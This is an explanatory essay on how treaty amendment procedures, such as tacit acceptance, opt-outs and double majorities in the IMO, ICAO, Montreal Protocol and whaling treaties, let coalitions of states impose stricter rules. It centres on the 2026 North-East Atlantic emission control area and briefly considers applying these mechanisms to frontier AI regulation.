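# How a coalition of states obtains stricter international rules that bind every party, and whether it could work for frontier AI

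## How states come to be bound by rules they did not choose

On 1 May 2026 a committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted stricter air-pollution limits for a stretch of sea from Portugal north to Greenland. The 27 member states of the European Union, Iceland, the United Kingdom and the European Commission had proposed them (MarineLink, *IMO Adopts World’s Largest Emission Control Area*, 2026). From 1 September 2028 (DNV, *North-east Atlantic joins the expanding network of ECAs*), ships of every flag in those waters must burn fuel with at most 0.10% sulphur, compared with 0.50% in most other seas, or clean their exhaust to match. Russia reserved its position, arguing that nobody had adequately substantiated the case for so large and varied an area (IMO, *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on Its Eighty-Fourth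 Session*, 2026). The limits will still bind Russian ships unless a large bloc of states objects before 1 March 2027 or Russia takes a formal step of its own.

The European states acted here as a coalition, which is a group of states, often from one region, that works together to get a stricter rule than the whole membership of a global body would choose on its own. They had a clear motive, since people on their coasts breathe the sulphur and nitrogen oxides that ships emit, while the shipowners who pay for cleaner fuel may live anywhere. These gases raise the risk of lung cancer, strokes and childhood asthma, according to IMO's *MEPC 84th session* (2026).

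Governments could face a similar situation over frontier AI models, the general-purpose models that are at or near the highest capability of their time. Some governments may want binding limits on how companies train or release these models, while others, including those with leading developers on their territory, do not. Such limits could be based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which some laws already use as a threshold for duties. No global body has authority over AI models comparable to the IMO's authority over ships' fuel. Whether states could create one, and whether it could bind reluctant states, depends a good deal on how existing bodies gained that power.

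### Consent as the starting point

No legislature stands above states. A treaty binds a state because that state agreed to it, and the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty about how treaties work, starts from that principle. Under its article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. A party, in the convention's vocabulary, is a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. States can consent by signing, by ratifying after signature, or by accession, which is the act of joining a treaty that others have already made. Once in, a party must perform the treaty in good faith. (There is one side door: a treaty rule can also come to bind outsiders if it hardens into customary international law.)

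Adopting a treaty's text and consenting to be bound by it are separate acts. Under article 9, a treaty conference can adopt a text by a two-thirds vote, but the text binds only the states that individually consent to it. Any state can stay out, even one that voted in favour.

Amendments work the same way by default. Under article 40 of the United Nations convention, an amendment does not bind an existing party that declines to join it, and the old version still governs relations between that party and the rest. If a coalition cannot persuade the others, article 41 allows it to tighten the rules among its own members, within limits, provided that it does not affect the other parties' rights. This would work poorly for a sulphur limit. The coalition's ships would pay for cleaner fuel while competitors under other flags used cheaper fuel in the same waters, and people on the coast would still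 breathe most of the smoke.

Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, gives several reasons to keep the principle of consent despite its awkward results. Express consent lets a government stake its reputation on a promise, and it gives parliaments and other domestic institutions a chance to review what they will have to carry out. Both make the resulting rules more legitimate, which makes states more likely to follow them. This is especially important because international law has almost no central means of punishing violators, a weakness Helfer calls the "compliance deficit".

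Helfer calls the resulting problem the "participation deficit". Any state can stay outside and benefit from other states' restraint, or hold out for better terms. Negotiators who want every state to join tend to accept weaker provisions. His example is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which he thought had little chance of slowing climate change unless all the major emitters joined.

Governments have nonetheless defended the default against wholesale change. The United Nations Secretariat once suggested that certain treaties might enter into force automatically for every state that had neither voted against them nor sent a notice opting out. States objected strongly, according to a 1985 review cited by Helfer. By then, many of the same states had accepted a similar arrangement for certain kinds of shipping rules within particular treaties.

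### Consenting in advance

Article 40 begins with "Unless the treaty otherwise provides", which gives a coalition an opening. Negotiators can write a different amendment procedure into a treaty, and a state that joins the treaty accepts that procedure. If the procedure lets a majority change the rules, the state has agreed in advance to changes whose content it does not yet know. Some procedures let a dissenting state opt out of an amendment by formally objecting, while others bind every state. At the International Monetary Fund, Helfer reports, certain amendments bind every member once three-fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes, approve them.

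Shipping adopted its own version after an earlier procedure failed. Under early shipping treaties, an amendment took effect only after a set share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted it, a procedure known as explicit acceptance. According to *Conventions*, IMO's account of its procedures, the parties to the 1960 treaty on safety of life at sea adopted amendments six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force. States incorporated all of them into a new treaty in 1974.

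That treaty used tacit acceptance, under which an adopted amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object before then. Suppose a treaty has 150 parties. Under the old procedure of explicit acceptance, with a two-thirds threshold, 100 governments must each get a document through their ministries, and perhaps their parliaments, before an amendment takes effect. Under tacit acceptance, with a one-third threshold for objections, it takes effect unless about 50 governments object. Governments with no strong view matter most to the result, because their inaction used to count against an amendment and now counts in its favour. According to IMO, amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

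States have been willing to give this kind of advance consent mainly for detailed standards, which drafters put in a treaty's technical annexes becauseparties can change those more easily than the main text. One reason is that shipping technology changes quickly, and a number that made sense when the parties signed may be obsolete before a full round of ratifications could replace it. Another reason is presumably political, since a government gives up less control when it lets others revise a fuel standard than when it lets them revise its basic obligations. The committee created the North-East Atlantic area by amending two regulations and an appendix in the air-pollution annex of MARPOL, the global treaty on pollution from ships, and left the treaty's main articles unchanged.

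Changes described as technical can have significant consequences. Moving a line on a chart can require thousands of ships to buy more expensive fuel. In an AI treaty, a training-compute threshold would look like an obvious candidate for an annex because experts might want to revise it often. But it could also determine which companies in which countries the treaty covers.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state that agrees in advance to be bound by treaty amendments adopted by majority vote has really consented to them. One argument is that a state joining such a treaty knowingly enters a process that will change its obligations over time. Helfer takes this argument from Oona Hathaway, who sets it out without necessarily endorsing it. Christian Tomuschat, whom Helfer also cites, calls anticipatory consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction", arguing that a state can accept a voting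 procedure without accepting the substance of its results.

Helfer sides more with Tomuschat because, in practice, a state that dislikes a new rule can often refuse to comply, whatever it agreed to earlier. It has more reason to refuse if it never approved the rule. Binding unwilling states may therefore increase the number of states formally bound but reduce compliance. Helfer does not think this trade-off is inevitable, because for some problems incentives and institutions make compliance each state's best option even if it never accepted the rule.

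Tomuschat's objection seems weaker the narrower the annex is. A government that joined a treaty on air pollution from ships could foresee later proposals for stricter sulphur limits. It would find it much harder to foresee how a general power to amend "rules on advanced AI" might be used ten years later, and might reasonably refuse to join a treaty that included such a power.

### The bodies, and who enforces their rules

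Most experience with rules of this kind comes from three global bodies. The IMO oversees more than 50 treaties and agreements, and committees open to its member states adopt changes to them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does comparable work for aircraft under a 1944 treaty, and its elected council of states adopts standards as annexes to that treaty. The ozone treaty, formally the Montreal Protocol of 1987, limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. All the states in the treaty gather regularly in a meeting of the parties, which can tighten the limits. *Collective Decision Making in International Governance* describes standing bodies of this last type as essentially "international legislatures" made up of member states, and treats them as the main setting for collective lawmaking.

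Comparing the committee with a legislature can mislead, because the committee can adopt rules without a vote. IMO's report records no vote on the North-East Atlantic area. Several delegations spoke in favour, and the committee settled the wording and adopted the amendments. The same session did hold a roll-call vote on a resolution condemning Iran's actions around the Strait of Hormuz, after Iran challenged the chair's conclusion that the committee wished to adopt it. The committee upheld the chair's conclusion by 59 votes to 3, with 32 abstentions and 38 member states absent from the room. A state can therefore get a vote by insisting on one, but a state that expects to lose may prefer to record its objections and let the decision pass.

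The IMO has no power to enforce its conventions. Enforcement falls first to the flag state, which registers a ship and whose law governs it wherever it sails. The flag state also decides the penalty for an offence in international waters. A port state, whose port a foreign ship enters, has more limited power. The IMO explains that under the 1974 safety treaty, port officers normally accept a ship's certificates. If they have clear grounds to believe that the ship does not match its certificates, they can keep it from sailing until it is safe. A coalition with busy ports can therefore put some pressure on foreign ships without the cooperation of the governments that registered them.

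### Three routes for a coalition

The most direct route is to win a vote in the global body, or to have enough support that nobody calls one. This works only if an amendment procedure already exists and the reluctant states are already parties, because a majority cannot bind them without the advance consent described above.

A coalition can also push the global body to act by passing a stricter law for its own ports, airports or market. Other states then have to choose between a patchwork of regional rules and a common standard close to the one the coalition wanted. Companies that must meet the regional rule anyway may start to prefer a global one, since it would put the same cost on their competitors. It is often hard to tell whether the global body acted because of this pressure or would have done so anyway.

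The remaining route is a non-party trade restriction, a treaty rule that bars or limits trade in the regulated goods with states outside the treaty. The ozone treaty has such a rule for the chemicals it controls. A state that stays out loses part of its market, so it may lose less by joining.

States that accept rules under pressure from regional laws or trade restrictions still formally consent to them. Helfer's example is the European Union's demand that Eastern European countries ratify certain treaties before they could join. Their governments might never have ratified the treaties otherwise, but they followed their own domestic procedures, so he does not count this as lawmaking without consent, whereas he does count a majority amendment that binds a dissenting state. The distinction matters in law, but it might matter little to a government facing the loss of its largest export market.

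States may more often be bound by pressure from outside the treaty system than by rules made within it. In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2014) examined competition law, climate change and the financing of terrorism to see whether states were moving away from consent. He found that treaty law stayed largely consensual, but that informal and unilateral forms of governance increasingly sidelined it. These forms depend less on consent and are often markedly hierarchical. His three fields do not include shipping, aviation or ozone, so his finding is a reason to take regional laws and market pressure seriously, but it does not prove that they worked there.

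### What each kind of evidence can show

Treaty texts establish what a majority may do and which states the result binds. They are the best evidence on whether a party can lawfully refuse a new rule, but they are nearly useless for predicting whether a majority will form. For example, nobody could have predicted the delay to the North-East Atlantic area from the amendment clause. The committee had provisionally approved the area in spring 2025 and planned to adopt it that October, but a dispute over separate climate rules for shipping pushed the decision to the following spring, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*.

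Establishing what happened, and in what order, requires case histories. They can show that a regional law came before a global one, and sometimes that negotiators were reacting to the regional law. But there are few case histories, and fewer historians probably study coalitions that sought stricter rules and failed.

Models are used to explain why a state would join, stay out or comply, given assumptions about what it gains from each. Helfer's claim that some rules are self-enforcing is an argument of this type, and it holds only where the gains have the structure he assumes. Laboratory experiments test this reasoning by giving similar choices to people playing for money, but unlike governments, those people do not answer to a parliament or a shipping industry.

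Evidence of whether anyone obeyed the rules comes from port officers' reports, fuel samples and readings of ships' exhaust. These records too have gaps, since officers can report only on the ships they board. No compliance records can exist for the North-East Atlantic sulphur limit before September 2028.

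## What treaty texts say about binding states that voted against

Article 16 of MARPOL, the ship-pollution treaty, lets any party decline to be bound by an amendment to an annex, so Russia can still exempt itself from the North-East Atlantic fuel limits without anyone's permission. The ozone treaty gives parties no such right when a majority tightens the limits on a chemical. This difference probably matters more to a coalition than the size of the majority it needs, because a rule achieves little if the states that cause most of the problem can decline it.

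### From proposal to binding rule in shipping

South Africa reproduced MARPOL in a schedule to its *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986* (1986). Article 16 lays down these steps for an amendment to an annex:

1. A party proposes the amendment. The IMO's Secretary-General circulates it to all IMO members and all parties to the treaty at least six months before the committee considers it.
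2. The committee debates the proposal. Parties to the treaty may take part even if they do not belong to the IMO.
3. The parties adopt the amendment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. IMO members that have not joined the treaty have no vote at this step.
4. The Secretary-General sends the adopted text to all the parties, which then have a period in which to object. The committee chooses the length of this period, but it cannot be shorter than ten months.
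5. The amendment fails if at least one-third of the parties object in that time. It also fails if the objecting parties' merchant fleets make up at least 50% of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of ships' internal volume.
6. Otherwise the amendment counts as accepted, and it enters into force six months later. It binds every party except those that have declared that they do not accept it or that it needs their express approval.

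An amendment therefore takes at least 16 months from adoption to entry into force, and at least 22 months from circulation. The committee gave the North-East Atlantic area the shortest objection period the treaty allows, ten months, which runs from 1 May 2026 to 1 March 2027. Entry into force would follow on 1 September 2027, a year before ships have to burn the cleaner fuel. The committee writes these terms into its resolutions. For example, IMO's *MEPC 278(70)*, on collecting ships' fuel consumption data, set 1 September 2017 as the date of acceptance and repeated both thresholds for blocking acceptance.

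A government that misses the objection deadline can still notify the Secretary-General, at any time before the amendment enters into force, that its express approval is necessary. The amendment will then not bind it until it gives that approval. Under article 16, a party that declines an amendment counts as a non-party for that amendment but remains bound by the rest of the treaty.

But opting out may not help the state's shipowners much. Article 5 of MARPOL requires parties to treat ships from non-parties no more favourably than their own, so a port state that has accepted a new limit has grounds to apply it to a ship whose flag state has not. In *Procedura milczącej zgody (tacit acceptance)*, the Polish foreign ministry lawyer Marciniak (2022) also reports a warning in the legal literature that other countries' maritime authorities may treat an objecting state's ships differently.

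The committee can also require explicit rather than tacit acceptance when it adopts an amendment to an annex, as opponents of the shipping climate rules wanted it to do in 2025. The amendment then needs formal acceptance from two-thirds of the parties, whose fleets must together make up at least 50% of world tonnage. Even after that, it binds only the parties that have declared their acceptance, so a government that does nothing stays outside the rule.

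Article 16 does not specify the majority needed for this decision. IMO committees otherwise decide by simple majority, according to Marciniak. If a simple majority is enough here, a government that does not want to oppose a popular rule openly could vote for both the rule and the switch, then never accept the rule.

Tacit acceptance is also limited to certain subjects. Amending the treaty's main articles or adding a new annex requires explicit acceptance. An amendment to an existing annex must relate to the substance of that annex and be consistent with the articles. An amendment on the structure of ships applies only to new ships unless it expressly provides otherwise. A coalition can therefore use tacit acceptance to tighten a fuel standard, but not to bring a new subject into the treaty.

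### A vote among 100 parties

Suppose a treaty with these rules has 100 parties, and a coalition of 45 wants a stricter limit. At the vote, 90 parties attend and 12 abstain. Abstentions normally do not count as votes, so 78 parties are "present and voting", and a two-thirds majority is 52 votes. The coalition has to win over seven other parties. If all 100 parties had voted for or against, it would have needed 67 votes in total.

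Suppose the coalition gets exactly 52 votes, with 26 against. The 26 losing states then have at least ten months to collect 34 objections, which is one-third of 100 rounded up. They need eight more states to object, and can look for them among the 22 that abstained or were absent. If they fail, each of the 26 can still opt out. If all of them do, the amendment will bind the other 74 states, including the 22 that never voted for it.

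The same coalition would probably lose under explicit acceptance. It would need 67 formal acceptances, so even if all 52 supporters completed their domestic procedures, 15 of the 22 uncommitted states would also have to accept.

Suppose that one of the objecting states runs a shipping registry with 17% of the world's tonnage. Its vote counts the same as that of a landlocked state with no ships. During the objection period, its objection counts as one of the 34 needed to block the amendment, and also adds 17 percentage points toward the alternative threshold of 50% of world tonnage. If three other states have registries with 14%, 11% and 8%, the four can block the amendment by objecting together, because they hold exactly 50%. Without the largest registry, the other three would hold 33% and might need a couple of dozen states with smaller fleets to make up the difference.

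A state with a large registry cannot block an amendment alone, but it can make a blocking group far easier to assemble. A coalition would be wise to find out what that state wants before the vote.

### Why silence came to count as acceptance

The failures of the 1960 safety treaty were part of a wider pattern under explicit acceptance. Marciniak reports that between 1962 and 1973 governments adopted seven groups of technical amendments to various IMO treaties, and only one group took effect. Because two-thirds of a treaty's parties had to accept an amendment, the number of acceptances needed rose as more states joined. As IMO points out, amending a treaty normally took more acceptances than bringing it into force had.

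The IMO took up the problem in 1971, and two of its committees worked on it in 1972 and 1973. They proposed model clauses for negotiators to adapt, since they did not think one standard clause would suit every treaty. Participants widely agreed that tacit acceptance should not apply to a treaty's basic articles, and some argued that explicit acceptance would sometimes be right even for technical annexes. MARPOL, which states concluded in 1973, allows for both views by making tacit acceptance the default for annexes but letting the committee require explicit acceptance instead.

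By Marciniak's count, governments had adopted 181 amendments to the 1974 safety treaty and 85 to MARPOL by 2022, which shows that the amendment procedure was no longer the main obstacle to changing these treaties. Many of the amendments were surely minor, so we can't tell from the totals how often a coalition got a stricter rule against real opposition.

Requiring states to accept an amendment explicitly can still delay it for years. In October 2016, states signed an amendment enlarging ICAO's Council from 36 members to 40. It needed 128 ratifications, and according to ICAO (2026), Ecuador provided the 128th on 12 June 2026, almost ten years later.

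### Aviation: a small council and a right to differ

The ICAO Council, which took so long to enlarge, can make rules within months under the 1944 Chicago Convention. Lawyers generally regard the convention as the first multilateral treaty with tacit acceptance. Article 54 tasks the Council with adopting the technical annexes, and article 90 requires two-thirds of its members to vote for an annex at a meeting called for that purpose. That means 24 votes out of 36, or 27 once the Council has 40 members.

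The Council then submits the annex to all member states. It takes effect within three months, or after a longer period if the Council sets one, unless a majority of member states register their disapproval first. The organisation has 193 members, according to ATC News' *International Civil Aviation Organization convenes Extraordinary Assembly* (2026), so 97 would have to disapprove to stop a standard that 24 governments can adopt. The Council follows the same steps when it amends an annex.

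Most states have no vote on these rules because they are not on the Council, though they can join its discussion of questions that especially affect their interests. All the member states elect the Council every three years, and they must give adequate representation to the states most important in air transport, to those that contribute most to navigation facilities, and to each major region.

Article 38 offsets much of this. A state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard in all respects, or deems it necessary to have different rules, must notify the organisation of the differences. When the Council amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules to match has 60 days from adoption to give notice. The Council then informs all the other states, but the state does not need its approval. This is closer to a duty to report than to a formal opt-out, so an ICAO "standard"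 binds a determined government less tightly than the word suggests.

If a state uses this freedom, other states may be entitled to refuse its aircraft. Under article 33, they must recognise its airworthiness certificates and crew licences only if its requirements meet or exceed the international minimum. If an aircraft did not meet an international standard when its home state certified it, article 39 requires a note on the certificate listing the shortcomings. Under article 40, an aircraft with such a note can fly internationally only with the permission of each state it enters.

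A new airworthiness standard applies to an aircraft type only if the manufacturer submits the prototype for certification at least three years after the standard's adoption. This protects manufacturers that have already settled on a design and presumably makes them less likely to fight a new standard.

The convention has a harsher procedure for amendments to its main text. These need a two-thirds vote of the Assembly, where every member state has one vote, and then ratification by at least two-thirds of the states. Normally they bind only the states that ratify them. But under article 94, the Assembly can provide that any state that fails to ratify within a set time after the amendment takes effect will cease to be a party and lose its membership. A state could still refuse such an amendment, but it would then lose its place in the system that sets the terms of international flight.

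### No opt-out for ozone, an easy one for whales

The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, goes further than the shipping and aviation treaties. Article 2(9) lets the parties "adjust" the permitted production and consumption of chemicals the treaty already controls. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the adjustment with two-thirds of the votes cast, provided that these include a majority of the voting developing countries that qualify for special terms under article 5 and a majority of the other voting parties.

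This double majority prevents either group from passing a decision without support from the other. Suppose that 90 developing countries and 45 other parties vote. The developing countries alone could supply the required two-thirds of the 135 votes, but the decision also needs a majority within each group, which means at least 46 of the developing countries and 23 of the other parties.

Once adopted, an adjustment binds all parties, including those that voted against it. It takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary notifies them, unless the decision sets another date. There is no objection period and no opt-out. Marciniak calls the treaty the best-known example of one that parties can change by majority without letting the minority opt out. A party that cannot accept an adjustment can withdraw from the treaty, though it would then face the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-parties.

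However, the power covers only the amounts and dates for chemicals already under control. To add a new group of chemicals to the treaty, the parties use an ordinary amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

In shipping, a 1992 protocol on compensation for oil spills similarly lets the parties raise the limits on shipowners' liability by a two-thirds vote. If fewer than a quarter of the parties object within 18 months, the increase takes effect after another 18 months and binds every party that has not left the protocol. Governments have used the procedure once, in 2000. The subject is again narrow, since the parties have already accepted the principle of limited liability and are revising only the amount.

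The 1946 whaling convention is at the other extreme. The International Whaling Commission can change catch limits and other detailed rules with three-quarters of the votes cast, a larger majority than any other treaty here requires. But any member can escape a change by objecting within 90 days of notification. If one does, the others get at least 90 more days to object. This extension lets a government that accepted a lower catch, expecting its rivals to do the same, reconsider when one of them declines. It also makes a general collapse more likely, because each objection gives the next government a reason to follow.

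In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero, which became known as the moratorium. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, so it did not bind some of the states with the largest whaling industries. Peru soon withdrew its objection. Japan withdrew its own after the United States threatened its access to American fishing waters. Norway kept its objection and has hunted whales commercially under it since 1993. Pressure from outside the treaty seems to have mattered more than the vote in changing Japan's position.

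Opt-outs would also seriously weaken a limit on frontier AI. Only a few states host the leading developers, so a single opt-out could exempt much of the activity the limit was meant to cover.

| Rules | Who votes | Majority to adopt | What can block them afterwards | Opt-out for one state | Minimum time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARPOL annexes | Parties present and voting | Two-thirds | Objections from one-third of parties, or from parties with 50% of world tonnage | Yes | 16 months from adoption |
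| Aviation annexes | The ICAO Council | Two-thirds of the Council | Disapproval by a majority of member states | Partial: a state may notify a difference | About 3 months from submission to states |
| Ozone adjustments | Parties present and voting | Two-thirds, including a majority of developing countries under article 5 and a majority of other parties | Nothing | No | 6 months from notification, unless the decision sets another date |
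| Oil-spill liability limits (1992 protocol) | Parties | Two-thirds | Objections from one-quarter of parties | No, except by leaving the protocol | Normally 36 months |
| Whaling catch limits | Commission members voting | Three-quarters | Nothing | Yes | 90 days from notification, longer if any member objects |

No set of treaty rules seems to combine an easy vote, broad subject matter and no opt-out. Where states gave up the right to opt out, they let the majority decide only a narrow range of matters and added other safeguards, such as the double majority for ozone and the long delay for oil-spill compensation. Five sets of rules are limited evidence, but the pattern fits what one would expect governments to accept.

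### The missing parliamentary vote

A parliament that approved MARPOL in the 1980s may never have voted on most of the rules now in the treaty's annexes. Explicit acceptance gave many parliaments a chance to intervene before a new rule could bind their country, and tacit acceptance removes that chance. In the early 1970s there was another reason to object to tacit acceptance, because the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, which would draft many of the amendments, was not yet open to every member state.

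Poland's experience suggests that the worry is practical. Marciniak argues that tacitly accepted amendments are international agreements under Polish law, so the government ought to approve or ratify each one during the 12 to 18 months when it can still object. For a long time, Poland generally did neither. The amendments still bound Poland internationally, because a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for not performing a treaty. But under the Polish constitution, a ratified agreement becomes part of domestic law only after it is published in the official journal. A country in this position may owe other states a duty that its own courts have no clear basis for enforcing.

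Marciniak nonetheless defends the procedure. He argues that states consented to it in advance, and points out that almost every IMO version lets a state opt out of an amendment. He adds that states still have to examine the content of each amendment.

A government can keep its domestic process under tacit acceptance. Finland, for example, regularly objects to IMO amendments because it needs more time for its own procedures, then withdraws the objections when those are complete. The United States occasionally declares that a particular amendment will need its express approval. Costa Rica has declared, when joining several treaties, that every future amendment will need its explicit consent. If many states did the same, they would bring back the delays that tacit acceptance was supposed to end.

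The defence is convincing for MARPOL, since a government that dislikes an amendment need only send a letter in time. It is less convincing for a government with a small maritime administration, which may struggle to follow every amendment and deadline. Some legal scholars raise this concern, especially about developing countries. Brazil reported difficulties in implementing the first amendments to the 1974 safety treaty, adopted in 1981, and Colombia did the same for amendments to MARPOL in 1986.

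Parties cannot opt out of ozone adjustments, so the defence of binding those that voted against has to rest on their earlier agreement to the procedure. That defence still holds because the majority's power is narrow. A government that has agreed to phase down a chemical can expect others to propose doing it faster, and its parliament can debate that risk before the country joins.

### What the clauses leave unexplained

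Governments can easily opt out of IMO amendments, but Marciniak found in the IMO's records that they rarely do, and that they very rarely object to an amendment's content. His examples are Malta's declaration on changes to the search and rescue treaty in 2004 and Tunisia's on changes to the collision regulations in 1993. He also found that objections from one-third of the parties, enough to block an amendment, do not occur in practice.

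The wording of article 16 is compatible with several explanations. Negotiators may soften a proposal until the likely objectors can accept it, in which case the blocking threshold has a great deal of influence without anyone using it. Some governments may see no point in objecting because they expect port states to apply the new rule to their ships anyway. Some may simply miss the deadline. Others may let an amendment bind them legally but not try to enforce it, which is less trouble than a formal objection and attracts less attention. Negotiating records could help distinguish the first explanation from the rest, while only ship inspections would reveal the last.

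## Treaty texts and practice on stricter limits in one region's waters

States have created eight emission control areas since 1997, the newest in the North-East Atlantic. Every ship in these sea areas must meet stricter air-pollution limits. The procedure is now familiar enough that *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), a commentary by the shipowners' association BIMCO, described the North-East Atlantic amendment as "rather uncontroversial" days after the IMO committee had failed to adopt it.

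### What coastal states have to show

The criteria are in appendix III to MARPOL's air-pollution annex, which Ireland reproduced in its Department of Transport's *Marine Notice No. 59 of 2024* (2024). Only parties may propose an area, and parties with a common interest in the same waters should submit one coordinated proposal. It must include:

- the boundaries of the area, marked on a chart
- the pollutants to be controlled: nitrogen oxides, sulphur oxides with fine particles, or all of them
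- the people and natural environments at risk
- an assessment showing that ships in the area contribute to air pollution or environmental damage
- the winds, terrain and sea conditions that affect where the pollution goes
- the pattern and density of ship traffic
- what the proposing states already do about the same pollutants from sources on land
- the cost of cutting ships' emissions compared with controls on land, and the economic effect on international shipping

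The requirement to describe measures on land makes it harder for a government to make foreign shipowners pay to clean air that its own factories and power stations pollute. The cost comparison has a similar purpose, since a proposal looks weak if spending the same money on land would clean more air.

But none of the criteria has a threshold. For example, Appendix III sets no minimum number of people exposed and no maximum cost per tonne of pollution avoided. The IMO must consider every proposal and take the criteria into account, but the parties decide how to weigh them. Russia's complaint about the North-East Atlantic was therefore a dispute over judgement that measurements could not have settled.

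### The limits inside an area

A ship that burns 0.50% sulphur fuel elsewhere and 0.10% fuel in an emission control area must have a written changeover procedure and must flush the higher-sulphur fuel out of its system before it enters. The crew also records the time and position of the changeover and how much low-sulphur fuel is in each tank.

The nitrogen oxide limits depend on the ship's age and the engine's rated speed. For engines rated below 130 revolutions per minute, the worldwide limit for ships built since 2011 is 14.4 grams per kilowatt-hour. Inside an area with stricter limits it falls to 3.4 grams, a cut of 76%, but only for ships built after a date the parties set for that area. For engines rated at *n* revolutions per minute, from 130 up to 2,000, the worldwide limit is 44 × *n*^−0.23 and the stricter one is 9 × *n*^−0.2. For an engine rated at 500 revolutions per minute, the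 limit therefore falls from about 10.5 grams to 2.6.

This difference between fuel and engine rules has a large effect in the early years. The Irish Department of Transport expected the North-East Atlantic area to cut sulphur oxides from ships there by 82% in 2030 if they switched to distillate fuel. It expected nitrogen oxides to fall by only about 3%, because most ships sailing that year will be too old for the engine rule to apply. Owners of existing ships do not have to pay for new engines, so they have less reason to oppose the proposal.

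### The North-East Atlantic, step by step

In late 2022, Ireland, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Portugal, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands began exploring an area with stricter limits. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, studied its feasibility, and the University of Porto estimated its costs and where the pollutants settle. Portugal coordinated the work, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026).

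By the time the proposal reached the IMO committee in 2025, all the European Union's member states supported it, including landlocked Austria and Hungary, which have not ratified the air-pollution annex. The Union is not a member of the IMO or a party to MARPOL, so it depends on its member states to speak and vote. Their governments agree on a common position beforehand, and on 10 October 2025 they formally agreed to support the area at the session that opened four days later.

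By then a technical group had found that the proposal met the criteria, and the committee had approved it in April 2025. *IMO's North-East Atlantic Emission Control Area faces delay* (Lin, 2025) reports that the committee approved it by consensus, and that the United States and Middle Eastern oil exporters did not oppose it as they did the separate climate rules. The lack of American opposition is weak evidence of consent, because the United States did not attend the April meeting, according to BIMCO.

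The dispute over the climate rules ended in October 2025 with a 57 to 49 vote to adjourn for a year, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*. The IMO's secretariat circulated the area's text again on 24 October 2025. The next session opened on 27 April 2026, three days after the six-month minimum that MARPOL requires after circulation had ended. If the secretariat had circulated the text a week later, the coalition might have had to wait until the November 2026 session.

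| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Coastal governments begin joint work |
| October 2024 | Ireland opens a public consultation |
| April 2025 | The committee approves the area |
| October 2025 | The committee adjourns without adopting it, and the secretariat recirculates the text |
| 1 May 2026 | The committee adopts the amendment |
| 1 January 2027 | Ships ordered from this date will need the cleaner engines to operate in the area |
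| 1 March 2027 | The period for objections ends |
| 1 September 2027 | The amendment enters into force, and the nitrogen limits apply to new ships |
| 1 September 2028 | The sulphur limit applies to all ships |

The last twelve months are a grace period that regulation 14 of the annex gives ships in every new area, and it covers only the fuel rules. For engines, IMO's *Resolution MEPC.407(84)* (2026) sets an early cutoff instead of a delay. A ship counts as new if its owner signed the building contract on or after 1 January 2027. A ship without a contract counts as new if the yard laid its keel on or after 1 July 2027, and any ship delivered from 2031 counts as new regardless. An owner who orders a ship in January 2027 must therefore plan for the cleaner engine two months before anyone knows for certain that the amendment has survived the objection period. This is workable because, under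 tacit acceptance, owners can safely assume that the amendment will survive.

### Whether the benefits exceed the costs

The case for the area rested on health. The Irish Department of Transport estimated that the area would prevent 2,900 to 4,300 premature deaths between 2030 and 2050. For 2030, it put the benefits at €0.82 billion to €1.23 billion and the costs of cleaner fuel and engines at €472 million, and concluded that the benefits "far outweigh the costs".

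That margin depends heavily on the price of fuel. The proposing states expected ships in the area to burn 4.65 million tonnes of 0.50% fuel oil in 2030 if nothing changed. Replacing all of it with marine gasoil, a cleaner distillate, would cost an extra €437 million a year by their estimate, as Lin reports, or $504 million. This implies a price gap of roughly $108 a tonne. But on 30 October 2025, Lin's figures for Rotterdam were $429 for the fuel oil and $701 for gasoil, a gap of $272. At those prices the switch would cost nearly $1.3 billion, or about €1.1 billion, which is within the range of the estimated health benefits. (The true figure would be slightly lower, since gasoil holds more energy per tonne.)

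One day's prices in one port are a poor forecast of prices in 2030, and ships could instead use a cheaper low-sulphur fuel oil, which cost $609 a tonne that day. The area may well be worth its cost, but the comparison is closer than the Irish notice suggests, and the criteria did not require the committee to redo it with current prices.

### How the areas spread

| Area | Adopted | Sulphur limit applies from | Stricter nitrogen limit for ships built from |
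|---|---|---|---|
| Baltic Sea | 1997 | 2006 | 2021 |
| North Sea | 2005 | 2007 | 2021 |
| North America | 2010 | 2012 | 2016 |
| United States Caribbean | 2011 | 2014 | 2016 |
| Mediterranean | 2022 | 2025 | None yet |
| Canadian Arctic | 2024 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Norwegian Sea | 2024 | 2027 | March 2026 |
| North-East Atlantic | 2026 | 2028 | 2027 |

The first areas began with a limit of 1.50% sulphur. The parties later lowered it to 1.00% starting in 2010 and 0.10% starting in 2015. Because one regulation sets the limit for all the areas, each reduction applied to every area that existed at the time. A coalition that obtains an area today gets the current limit without having to negotiate it.

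States created no new areas for eleven years after 2011, then created four in under four years. One possible reason is that the worldwide sulphur limit fell from 3.50% to 0.50% in 2020, which made the further step to 0.10% smaller. Geography probably helped too. IMO's *Resolution MEPC.392(82)* (2024) created the Canadian Arctic and Norwegian Sea areas together, and the North-East Atlantic area will connect those two to the North Sea and the Mediterranean. From September 2028, a ship sailing from the Baltic to the Suez Canal by the usual coastal route will have to meet the 0.10% limit the whole way.

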